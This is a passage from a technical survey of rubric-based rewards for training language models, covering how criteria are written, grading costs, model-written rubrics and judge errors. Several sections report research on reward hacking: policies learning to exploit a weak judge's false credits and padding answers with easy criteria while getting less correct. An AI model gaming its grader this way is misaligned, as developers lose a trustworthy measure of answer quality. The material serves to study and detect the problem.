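Next, the writer turns each requirement into a criterion that a grader can check separately. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial advice, gave its experts rules for this. A criterion should cover one thing, include all the information the grader needs, have an answer that most readers would agree on, and not repeat another criterion. The dose rubric used in earlier examples breaks the rule about information, because a judge can apply "gives the right dose" only if it can calculate the dose. Changing the criterion to "states that each dose is 300 mg" removes the need for that calculation.

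The rule that each criterion should cover only one thing is harder to follow. In a sample PRBench rubric about a bank's cash reserves, one criterion is worth 10 points and requires the answer to list four specific steps. An answer that lists only three gets no points for it. Splitting the criterion into four would allow partial credit, but would also make the rubric longer and require four weights instead of one.

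Graders could instead award half marks within a criterion. Sharma and colleagues tried this by adding a "partially satisfied" verdict. They measured agreement between people and model judges with macro F1, which is 1 when all verdicts match. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Any extra option would cause some of this drop by adding ways to disagree, but half marks didn't make grading more consistent.

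The PRBench experts weighted each criterion by choosing one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. Critically important criteria get 8 to 10 points, important ones 4 to 7 and slightly important ones 1 to 3. The levels make the weights more consistent, but they don't ensure that the most important requirement outweighs the others. In the rubric about cash reserves, at least four criteria have the maximum weight of 10.

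The writer also lists errors to avoid, which takes some knowledge of how models go wrong. One PRBench example deducts points for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. Language models seem to be worse at anticipating such errors. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the trained policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the pitfalls weren't specific enough to penalise the mistakes the policy made.

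Finally, someone has to check the rubric. For PRBench, a second expert edited each draft, software checked it against the writing rules, and an independent expert accepted or rejected every criterion. Trying the rubric on real answers can reveal other problems, such as a criterion that every answer meets or wording that leads two people to grade the same answer differently.

### Where experts disagree

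In PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria. But the average rubric has 17.6 criteria, so if the disputed ones were spread at random, about a third of rubrics would have none. Disputed criteria matter most when the reward is all-or-nothing, because one mistaken criterion can leave a good answer with no credit.

The experts agreed less about grading. Pairs of experts graded two models' answers to 101 tasks, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the experts had marked half of the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.589 would mean they gave the same verdict about 79% of the time. Two of the three language models that Akyürek and colleagues tried as judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

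The 93.9% figure probably overstates how much the experts agree about what a rubric should contain, because the reviewers saw a finished list and had to find fault with it. Sharma and colleagues warn that a model-written rubric may influence the people who review it, and a rubric drafted by another person could do the same. Two lawyers writing separately might produce quite different lists and still accept most of each other's criteria.

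### The hours

Three benchmarks give an idea of how much work rubrics take. Their rubrics were meant for testing models, but rubrics for training need the same kind of work.

| Benchmark | Writers | Prompts | Criteria | Criteria per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | 9.7 |
| PRBench | 182 legal and financial professionals | 1,100 | 19,356 | 17.6 |
| ResearchRubrics | three people per prompt, with strong science or technical backgrounds | 101 | 2,593 | 25.7 |

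ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work. That is about 28 hours per prompt, or 65 minutes per criterion, although the total also covers tasks such as writing the prompts. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, each prompt would cost about $1,400.

Training needs far more prompts than testing does. At 65 minutes per criterion, an average rubric from Gunjal and colleagues would take about eight hours, and rubrics for all 20,000 of their medical prompts would take one person about 80 working years. A developer could save time with fewer reviews and simpler questions, but even at one hour per rubric, the full set would take ten working years.

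### Letting language models write the rubrics

The usual solution is to have language models write the rubrics. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, describe how a team led by the Chinese car maker Li Auto produced rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat. The process has three stages:

1. A model reads the prompt, a sample answer and a set of general principles, and then drafts a rubric. The sample answer is there because models that see only the prompt tend to write generic or irrelevant criteria.
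2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produce drafts in this way. A model then merges them, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
3. A model studies two answers that score well on the merged rubric and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it also handles an unusual input efficiently.

The last stage is meant to keep the rubric hard enough to separate answers as the policy improves. Even a strong open model, Qwen3-235B, averaged only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics. For the dose question, this stage might add a criterion about converting 300 mg into millilitres of syrup, which would help the parent. But it could also add criteria for details that both sample answers include and no parent needs. The medical and writing rubrics averaged more than 30 criteria per prompt.

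To test the process, Li and colleagues generated new rubrics for the prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*. A 14-billion-parameter policy trained on the original medical rubrics scored 47.7 on HealthBench, and one trained on the new rubrics scored 62.1. The three-stage process isn't the only possible cause of this large gain, because GPT-4o wrote the original rubrics and a later generation of models wrote the new ones.

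With further training, their best 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, it scored 58.5 to GPT-5's 85.7. A small model can therefore learn to do very well on a rubric-graded medical test without matching the larger model's scientific knowledge.

### Where the expertise enters

The HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues suggests that expertise is needed more for the reference answer than for writing the rubric. Policies trained on clinicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained on rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer scored 35.9%. When the model wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, the policies scored 32.0%.

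Using a larger model to write the rubrics made less difference. In a separate comparison of six models that wrote rubrics without reference answers, the trained policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, with GPT-4o's rubrics producing the highest score. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter open model led to 31.9%, close to the 32.7% from a model in the same family with ten times as many parameters.

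In this approach, most of the expertise comes from the reference answer. The expert decides what to tell the patient, and the model turns that answer into a checklist. This saves a lot of work when good answers already exist, for example in a teaching collection. When they don't, someone still has to write or approve one for each prompt. Unlike a rubric, a reference answer doesn't show which of its points are essential or which mistakes would be dangerous, so the model has to guess.

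The test also depended on clinicians, who wrote the HealthBench criteria used to show that the model-written rubrics worked. In a field with no such benchmark, a developer would need experts to write some rubrics for testing, even if models wrote all the training rubrics.

*ResearchRubrics* found that agreement between human graders and model judges fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56 when a language model rewrote the experts' criteria with extra qualifications and examples. Short examples in the original criteria had raised agreement by one to three points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion can't replace expert curation. Their experiment tested whether a model could rewrite criteria without changing how graders apply them, not whether it could write a useful rubric from a good answer, so the result is compatible with the study described above.

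Expert knowledge can also come from existing text. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 research questions in 75 fields. Some of its criteria come from survey articles, in which specialists have summarised what matters on a topic. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a method that lets a model look up rubrics for other questions while it writes a new one.

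A model can also learn to write rubrics without a reference answer. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a "teacher" version of a rubric writer sees the question and a reference answer, while a "student" version sees only the question. The student learns to match the teacher's word choices and then writes rubrics for questions that have no reference answer, so the developer needs reference answers only for training.

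### The grading load

Suppose a developer trains on N prompts for E passes through the data, with G answers per prompt and K criteria per rubric. The number of calls to the judge is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{one call per criterion:} &\quad E \times N \times G \times K \\
\text{one call per answer:} &\quad E \times N \times G
\end{aligned}
$$

In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained models on the medical and science parts of RubricHub. The judge graded all the criteria for an answer in one call, so five passes with 16 answers per prompt took 80 calls per prompt. That came to about 1.0 million calls for the 12,519 medical prompts and about 1.6 million for the 19,806 science prompts. At 30 criteria per medical prompt, a separate call for each criterion would have raised the medical total to about 30 million.

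Separate calls are also less efficient because the judge has to process the prompt and answer again for each criterion. If the prompt and answer total 1,000 tokens and each criterion is 40, a rubric of 30 criteria takes 2,200 input tokens in a single call and 31,200 in separate calls. Some providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which narrows the difference in price.

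Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, nevertheless recommend grading each criterion in a separate call to the judge. When a judge grades many criteria together, its verdict on one can influence its verdict on the next, so a well-written answer may also get credit for facts it doesn't contain. Their software makes the separate calls and tracks their cost.

They tested it in a small training run with 321 prompts from AdvancedIF, the benchmark of complicated instructions. The prompts had an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria each. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged them. The judging cost about $12 for 50 updates of 32 prompts each. That covered 12,800 answers and about 95,000 verdicts, or roughly 8,000 verdicts per dollar.

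At that price, 30 million verdicts would cost about $3,800. This is a rough guide, since longer answers or a stronger judge would cost more. In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost five to six times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. Grading is still cheap compared with expert labour. The $1,400 assumed for one ResearchRubrics prompt would buy about 11 million verdicts at the Gemini price.

A smaller, cheaper judge can also make training less effective. Li and colleagues trained the same policy separately with four judges, and its HealthBench score was 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 66.4 with a 235-billion-parameter one. Grading also takes time, and Rezaei and colleagues point out that slow replies, failed calls and a provider's rate limits can all delay the next training update.

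The $12 run brought only a small improvement. On 81 prompts outside the training set, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after 25 updates, then fell to 0.629 by update 45. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version and measure its gain, which tends to exaggerate the improvement. When they generated new answers and graded them with GPT-5.4-mini, the gain shrank to 0.023, small enough to be due to chance.

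Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while the policy still failed some criteria about content and facts. This fits the earlier arithmetic about easy and hard credit, because a model can learn to bold names within a few updates but can't learn a fact that appears in none of its answers.

### Training without a judge

Rezaei and colleagues remove the judge by giving the rubric to a copy of the model. Their method relies on models writing much better answers when given the rubric. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B met 33% of the medical criteria when given only the prompt and 78% when also given the rubric. Training is meant to pass some of this improvement on to a policy that is given only the prompt.

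The policy writes one answer to the prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the prompt, the rubric and the policy's answer. At each point in the answer, the copy assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the policy's probabilities toward the copy's by reducing the loss

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}),\; \pi_0(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)\right]
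$$

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the frozen copy, q is the prompt, R is the rubric, and y_<t is the part of the T-token answer written so far. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. (It is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a limit on how much any one term can contribute.)

The method uses neither rewards nor groups of answers, so it has no zero-variance groups. In the dose example, suppose the policy has written "each dose should be" and the rubric includes the correct dose, 300 mg. The copy will give a high probability to "300", and training will make that number more likely even if the policy has never written it. Neither a binary reward nor the additive score can do this when all eight answers in a group are wrong. But the policy may learn to state the number without learning how to calculate it.

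The researchers trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with this method and with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the GRPO judge. GPT-5.4 graded the final answers. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over the untrained models.

| Method | RubricHub medical | HealthBench | RubricHub science | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a judge | 7.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Self-distillation | 8.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |

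Self-distillation and GRPO did about equally well overall. Self-distillation did better on prompts like those used in training, while GRPO did better on HealthBench. Most of the results come from single training runs, and GRPO beat self-distillation in some settings when it had a stronger judge. Self-distillation gained far less than the 45 points Qwen-2.5-7B gained from reading the medical rubric.

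Self-distillation's savings are clearer than any difference in quality. It needs one answer per prompt instead of 16, and no judge calls during training. It still needs a rubric for every prompt, so it doesn't reduce the work of writing them. If a criterion is wrong, the copy will tend to write answers that meet it anyway, and the policy will learn to do the same.

### What a checker costs

A checker that compares a final number with a stored answer takes almost no computing time. Test suites for code take more, but they don't need a language model. Most of the effort goes into preparation. Someone has to solve the problem or write the tests, and the checker has to recognise a right answer in whatever form the policy writes it. Even for multiple-choice questions, Gunjal and colleagues needed GPT-4o as a backup when their program couldn't find the chosen letter in an answer.

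Test suites can reject right answers, as the mathematics checkers in *Hybrid Reinforcement* did. Suppose a task asks for two numbers that add up to a target, in no specified order, but the test expects the smaller one first. A correct program that returns the larger one first will fail. A test suite can also be too lenient. For example, if it uses only small inputs, it can pass a program that would be far too slow on large ones.

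A faulty test makes the same mistake each time it runs, so generating more answers doesn't average the error out. If the test rejects every correct program that the policy writes, the whole group scores 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to training. If some programs happen to return the numbers in the order the test requires, training reinforces an arbitrary habit. Training also reinforces any shortcut that the test accepts.

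Errors in a rubric are just as persistent, but their effect depends on the criterion. If the dose rubric wrongly listed the dose as 500 mg, Answer B, which recommends 500 mg, would score 1 and Answer A, with the correct 300 mg, would score 0. A binary reward with the same mistake would give the same scores. If the rubric instead had the wrong daily maximum, a fully correct answer would lose only 0.1 under the additive score. A binary reward that checked only the dose wouldn't be affected, while one that required all five criteria would give that answer a score of 0.

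A binary reward is cheapest when the answer is known and a program can check it. For open-ended advice, a language model has to act as the judge and read every answer, even when the reward is binary. A rubric needs no more calls than this if all its criteria go into one call, so it costs more to run only because the judge reads and writes more in each call.

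## When the judge credits a criterion that was not met

A correct rubric can still produce a wrong score, because a language model decides which criteria each answer meets. For example, the last item in the dose rubric is a warning about other medicines that contain the same drug. Suppose an answer says only "ask a pharmacist before combining medicines". The judge might wrongly accept this as the warning, although the parent still doesn't know that a cold remedy could contain a second dose.

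The judge was right to credit Answer B for showing a calculation, but the criterion was too weak. To tell a judge's mistake from a weak criterion, researchers can give the same answer and rubric to better judges. The first judge made a mistake if the better judges refuse the credit, and the rubric is too weak if they also grant it.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI built their study around this comparison. They found both problems, including rubrics that favored worse answers even when a good judge applied them. Their first experiments, however, deal only with the judge's mistakes.

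### Two training judges and a panel

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the same medical and science prompts and RubricHub rubrics that Rezaei and colleagues used for self-distillation. Each subject had two runs that differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o-mini, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger open model from OpenAI. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers during evaluation but did not affect training.

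To choose the two judges, the team had several models grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority. "Wrongly credited" in the table means the judge marked a criterion as met and the panel did not. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly credited |
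|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 5.0 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

Even at an error rate of 10%, a much larger share of the judge's credits can be false, because answers from a weak policy fail to meet most of the criteria. Suppose the panel would mark 30 of 100 medical criteria as met. At GPT-4o-mini's error rates, the judge would fail to credit about 7 of those and wrongly credit about 10 others, so 10 of its 33 credits, or 30%, would be false. In science, about 20 of its 45 credits would be false.

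### The exploitation rate

Training can make this worse when the judge keeps making the same mistake. If it regularly accepts vague warnings, answers with vague warnings earn more reward, and GRPO makes such answers more common. Random mistakes favor different kinds of answer each time, so they don't push the policy in a consistent direction.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect every 25 updates, using 300 held-out prompts in each subject. They listed the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

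$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion for every prompt. Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the judge newly credits an answer to the dose question with meeting three criteria: showing a calculation (weight 2), stating the daily maximum (weight 1) and warning about other medicines (weight 1). If the panel unanimously rejects only the warning, the exploitation rate is the warning's weight divided by the total weight of 4, or 25%. If one panel member accepts the warning, the rate is 0, so the measure tends to undercount false credits.

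| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the new credit was for criteria that no panel member thought the answers met. The judge's scores kept rising until at or near the end of the run. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 after 250 updates, then fell to 0.36 after 450. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, describes the same pattern in its summary of *Rubric Dropout*, a paper on trying to prevent this by changing the rubric during training.

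Part of the increase in the exploitation rate may reflect slower progress. As the policy makes fewer real improvements, false credits make up a larger share of newly credited criteria, even if their number stays the same. A criterion also counts as newly credited if the judge credits it at one checkpoint, does not credit it at the next, and then credits it again.

HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria and GPT-4.1 as the grader, provides a separate check. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 updates, then fell to 27.7% after 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% after 350 updates and still scored 31.6% after 450. Training with the weaker judge therefore improved the policy, but later updates undid about a fifth of the gain.

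Larger policies exploited the weak judge just as much. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started with an exploitation rate near 39% and ended about 25 points higher. The panel gave their answers better scores overall, but a similar share of the credit they newly gained was false.

The panel's members are also language models, so the team compared them with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The panel members had macro-F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 0.80 in both. Since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as closely as the panel members did, some of the credits it gave that the panel rejected may have been correct. The answers in this check came from older GPT-4 models,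 so it doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy that has learned to write for a particular judge.

Computing costs also limited the team to one training run for each combination of policy, judge and subject, so they could not measure how much the exact percentages vary between runs. The difference between the two judges is large and appears in both subjects, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

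### How the judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits across the four main runs. They used GPT-5.4 to describe each mistake in one sentence, based on the explanations from the training judge and the panel, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions. There were three main kinds of mistake. The examples below apply the study's definitions to the dose question.

| Mistake | Share | Example criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
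|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | States the interval between doses and the daily maximum | Gives only the interval |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that each dose is 300 mg | Says to give 15 mg per kilogram but never states the dose |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | Warns about other medicines containing the drug | Gives general advice about combining medicines |

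In nearly all cases of the first kind, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. The second kind included answers that made a recommendation without the required reason. Most answers of the third kind were on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

The judge was already instructed to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. The exception was a list introduced by a phrase such as "for example" or "including", where one item was enough. A judge therefore has to work out whether a list contains requirements or examples, and a rubric writer can make this easier with careful wording.

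GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than weaknesses of one model. But the same two models described and sorted all the cases, which could have made the judges look more alike than they were.

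Rubric writers can prevent some of these mistakes by following the PRBench rule that each criterion should cover one thing. If the interval and the daily maximum are separate criteria, an answer that gives only the interval can't earn credit for both through a single mistaken verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend grading each criterion in a separate call, but this changed agreement by less than 1.5 points in the medical comparison with human experts.

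### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. Their self-internalization gap measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy reads 300 prompts together with their rubrics and writes ten answers to each. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy, once with the rubric and once without it. For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt q with rubric R, the gap is

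$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid q) - \log \pi(y \mid q, R)\Big]$$

where π is the policy. The reported value is the average over all the answers. It is normally negative, because an answer written with the rubric is usually more probable when the rubric is present, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers without help.

Suppose the rubric gives the dose. Where the answer states it, the policy might assign "300" a probability of 0.9 with the rubric and 0.1 without it, a difference in log-probability of −2.2. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.6, the difference shrinks to −0.4. Learning to write a vague warning that satisfies only a weak judge shouldn't shrink the difference this way, because an answer written with the rubric would usually contain the proper warning.

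In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, then levelled off or widened again. This point was always within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. Nothing in the training judge's own score indicated that training should stop.

The gap could also move toward zero if the answers written with the rubric got worse and so became more like the ordinary ones. The researchers ruled this out for the two runs with GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the panel scored the answers written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout.

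Stopping at the right time would have preserved only a little quality in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the panel's best score, while the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest was 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. The developer also has to train past the best point to recognize it, and then return to a saved copy. Because the method treats rubric-guided answers as the goal, it can't show that the rubric is poor.

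### Larger judges and more accurate ones

A judge's size doesn't determine its accuracy. In the panel comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited more than 30% of the criteria, while GPT-OSS-20B, which has fewer parameters, wrongly credited less than 6%.

Small judges seem to need rubrics more than large ones do. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, replacing plain ratings with rubrics helped policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge but made almost no difference with a 14-billion-parameter one. One likely reason is that the smaller judge knows less about what a good answer should contain, and the rubric supplies some of that knowledge. But the judge still has to compare the answer with each criterion, and small models often do this badly.

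*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as judges of science answers, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. The researchers obtained verdicts in three ways: by asking the model to write one, by comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", and by using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from the model's internal activations. Training the probe left the language model unchanged.

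| Size of judge | Written verdict (macro-F1) | Yes/No probabilities (macro-F1) | Probe (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The smallest probe agreed with GPT-4o better than the written verdicts of a model 13 times its size. Training on GPT-4o's verdicts gave the probe an advantage, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts reached only 0.71 after similar training. The small model apparently contains information about whether an answer meets a criterion, but its written verdicts don't reliably reflect that information.

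Most of the errors in the written verdicts were false credits. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts wrongly credited 33.7% of all criteria and wrongly refused 4.2%, while the probe wrongly credited 6.7% and wrongly refused 9.0%. In one example, the question was which process releases most of the energy in stars, and the answer stated only that fusion turns hydrogen into helium. The written verdict credited a criterion that also required an explanation that fusion converts mass into energy, but GPT-4o and the probe did not.

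The researchers then used the judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy, and GPT-4o graded its answers to 100 held-out questions. The policy scored 0.232 before training, 0.643 after training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, 0.594 with the 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts, and only 0.506 with the 8-billion-parameter probe, the most accurate judge in the table. In a small sample of groups from the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter probe gave nearly the same high score to every answer in a group, which left GRPO little real difference to learn from.

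A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore only partly predicts how useful it will be in training, because the policy's answers keep changing. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on answers from unfamiliar models. The training results also come from one run per judge, and the confidence intervals for the two best policies overlap widely, so it isn't clear that the small probe was better than the larger model's written verdicts.

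### Judges that prefer model-written text

Even frontier models may be unreliable judges of writing. In September 2026, Meta published an experiment in which a model replaced the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion of a published computer-science paper. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), model judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. Each judge saw the pair in both orders, and the replacements had to stay within about 15% of the original's length.

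When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the model's version scored higher every time. Meta found that these rubrics tended to penalize authors for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and fluent prose. The rubrics therefore contributed to the model's higher scores, but the reported results don't separate their effect from the judge's own preferences.

Meta's researchers revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher, then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the new rubrics. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 blind comparisons on sections of their own papers, and readers preferred it 19 times out of 20 in a similar test with stories. These 38 judgments show that the trained model improved, but none compared a model's text with an expert's, so they can't confirm that the judges were wrong to prefer the original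 replacements.

An AI judge's preference for model-written text can be right. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes a study by two Harvard researchers who compared human reviews of academic papers with reviews by Claude Opus. An AI judge preferred Claude's review in every pair. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred Claude's review 87% of the time. Developers therefore need human judgments of the same texts before treating a judge's preference as bias.

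### Checkers and right-or-wrong judges

A program that compares the final dose with 300 can't make the three common mistakes, because it doesn't interpret prose. It gives no credit for an implied dose or for general advice about dosing. A test suite with a binary reward gives 0 to code that fails even one test, so meeting only part of the requirement earns no credit.

A language model that judges only whether an answer is right doesn't have this protection. It might accept "300 to 500 mg" because the range includes the right dose, or work out a number that the answer doesn't contain and give the answer credit for it. It gives fewer verdicts than a rubric judge, but each false one changes the reward more. Wrongly accepting the dose raises a binary reward from 0 to 1, while wrongly crediting the warning adds only 0.1 to the additive score.

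*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared automated tests with a model judge in a related task, choosing problems to train a 4-billion-parameter coding model. The researchers wanted problems that a weak model usually failed and a strong one usually solved. In one version, tests determined which attempts were correct. In the other, a language model compared the attempts with the known solution and also checked whether the problems were valid.

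Before training, the coding model solved 36.8% of LiveCodeBench-Pro, a set of competition problems. Training on problems selected with tests raised this to 42.8%, while training on problems selected by the language model judge lowered it to 28.0%. Both versions used tests to calculate the reward during training, so the judge's mistakes in choosing problems were enough to make the model worse on this benchmark. On a version that revealed each problem over several messages, the judge-selected problems raised the score from 23.0% to 34.4%, but the test-selected ones raised it further, to 43.2%.

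## How a correctly applied rubric can reward coverage over correctness

A better judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. In the dose example, even a perfect judge would give Answers A and B the same score, although only A has the right dose. In several experiments from 2026, training on rubric scores produced models that met more criteria but wrote answers that other judges rated worse.

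### Why the policy learns easy criteria first

The additive score measures an answer's coverage, the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that it meets. Each criterion has a fixed weight, so raising the policy's chance of meeting it by ten percentage points adds the same amount to the average score whether the criterion is hard or easy to meet.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a triage decision, which settles how urgently a patient needs care, with a reminder to stay hydrated. If the rubric gives both equal weight, they add the same amount to the reward. But the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model may not reliably have, while the reminder is a stock phrase learned in pre-training. Training a model to maximise its average score therefore doesn't favour the decision over the reminder.

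Difficulty can even outweigh importance. Let p_j be the policy's chance of meeting criterion j, which has weight w_j out of a total of W. Suppose, as a simplification, that training can adjust the log-odds θ_j of meeting each criterion separately. The pull toward meeting criterion j, measured by how fast the average score E[r] rises with θ_j, is then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{w_j}{W}\, p_j\,(1 - p_j)$$

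The factor p_j(1 − p_j) is small when the policy almost never meets a criterion, because the answers in a group then rarely differ on it. Suppose the policy gives the right dose 2% of the time and meets each of the other four criteria 30% of the time. The pull toward the right dose is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.01. The pull toward the warning about other medicines is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.021, although the warning has a fifth of the dose's weight. The combined pull toward the four easier criteria is almost 11 times the pull toward the right dose.

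In a real network, the same parameters affect every criterion, so the pulls from different criteria interact. For this reason, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its version as an argument about what the reward favors, not a proof of what the training algorithm will do.

Compensation also has a limit on a short rubric. Once the policy always writes answers like B, it already earns all the easy points, and only a correct dose can raise its score further. Training can still reinforce a correct dose if the policy sometimes produces one. On a long rubric, the easy points take much longer to run out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a training prompt from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The prompt's rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing the urgent warning signs earns 10 points, stating that the pain followed a car accident earns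 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury earns 7. An answer that omits the warning signs can more than make up the lost 10 points by repeating that the pain followed an accident and describing whiplash, which together earn 15.

### What the rubric leaves out

Anything the criteria don't cover has no effect on the score. Suppose the policy expands Answer A until it meets all five criteria, but the longer answer puts the dose after two pages on the causes of fever, recommends an unnecessary blood test, and falsely claims that milk makes the medicine work faster. Its additive score is still 1.

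A rubric writer could add a criterion against each of these faults, but it's easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the resulting imbalance in 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. An answer meets what they call a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as an invented eligibility rule or any medical error. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest uncategorised. In HealthBench, which has many penalty items, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

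Presence-based criteria can still test correctness, so these figures don't mean that 90% of the weight ignores the truth. For example, only an answer containing the right dose meets the criterion "States that each dose is 300 mg." Criteria that require a specific statement like this made up about half of the total weight. But each one checks a single fact, and an answer that meets it can still say something false elsewhere.

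### The same problem in pay and in marking

Economists have studied a similar problem in setting wages. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Stronger incentives for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage. A developer using GRPO can't do the equivalent, because the policy would learn nothing if every answer got the same reward.

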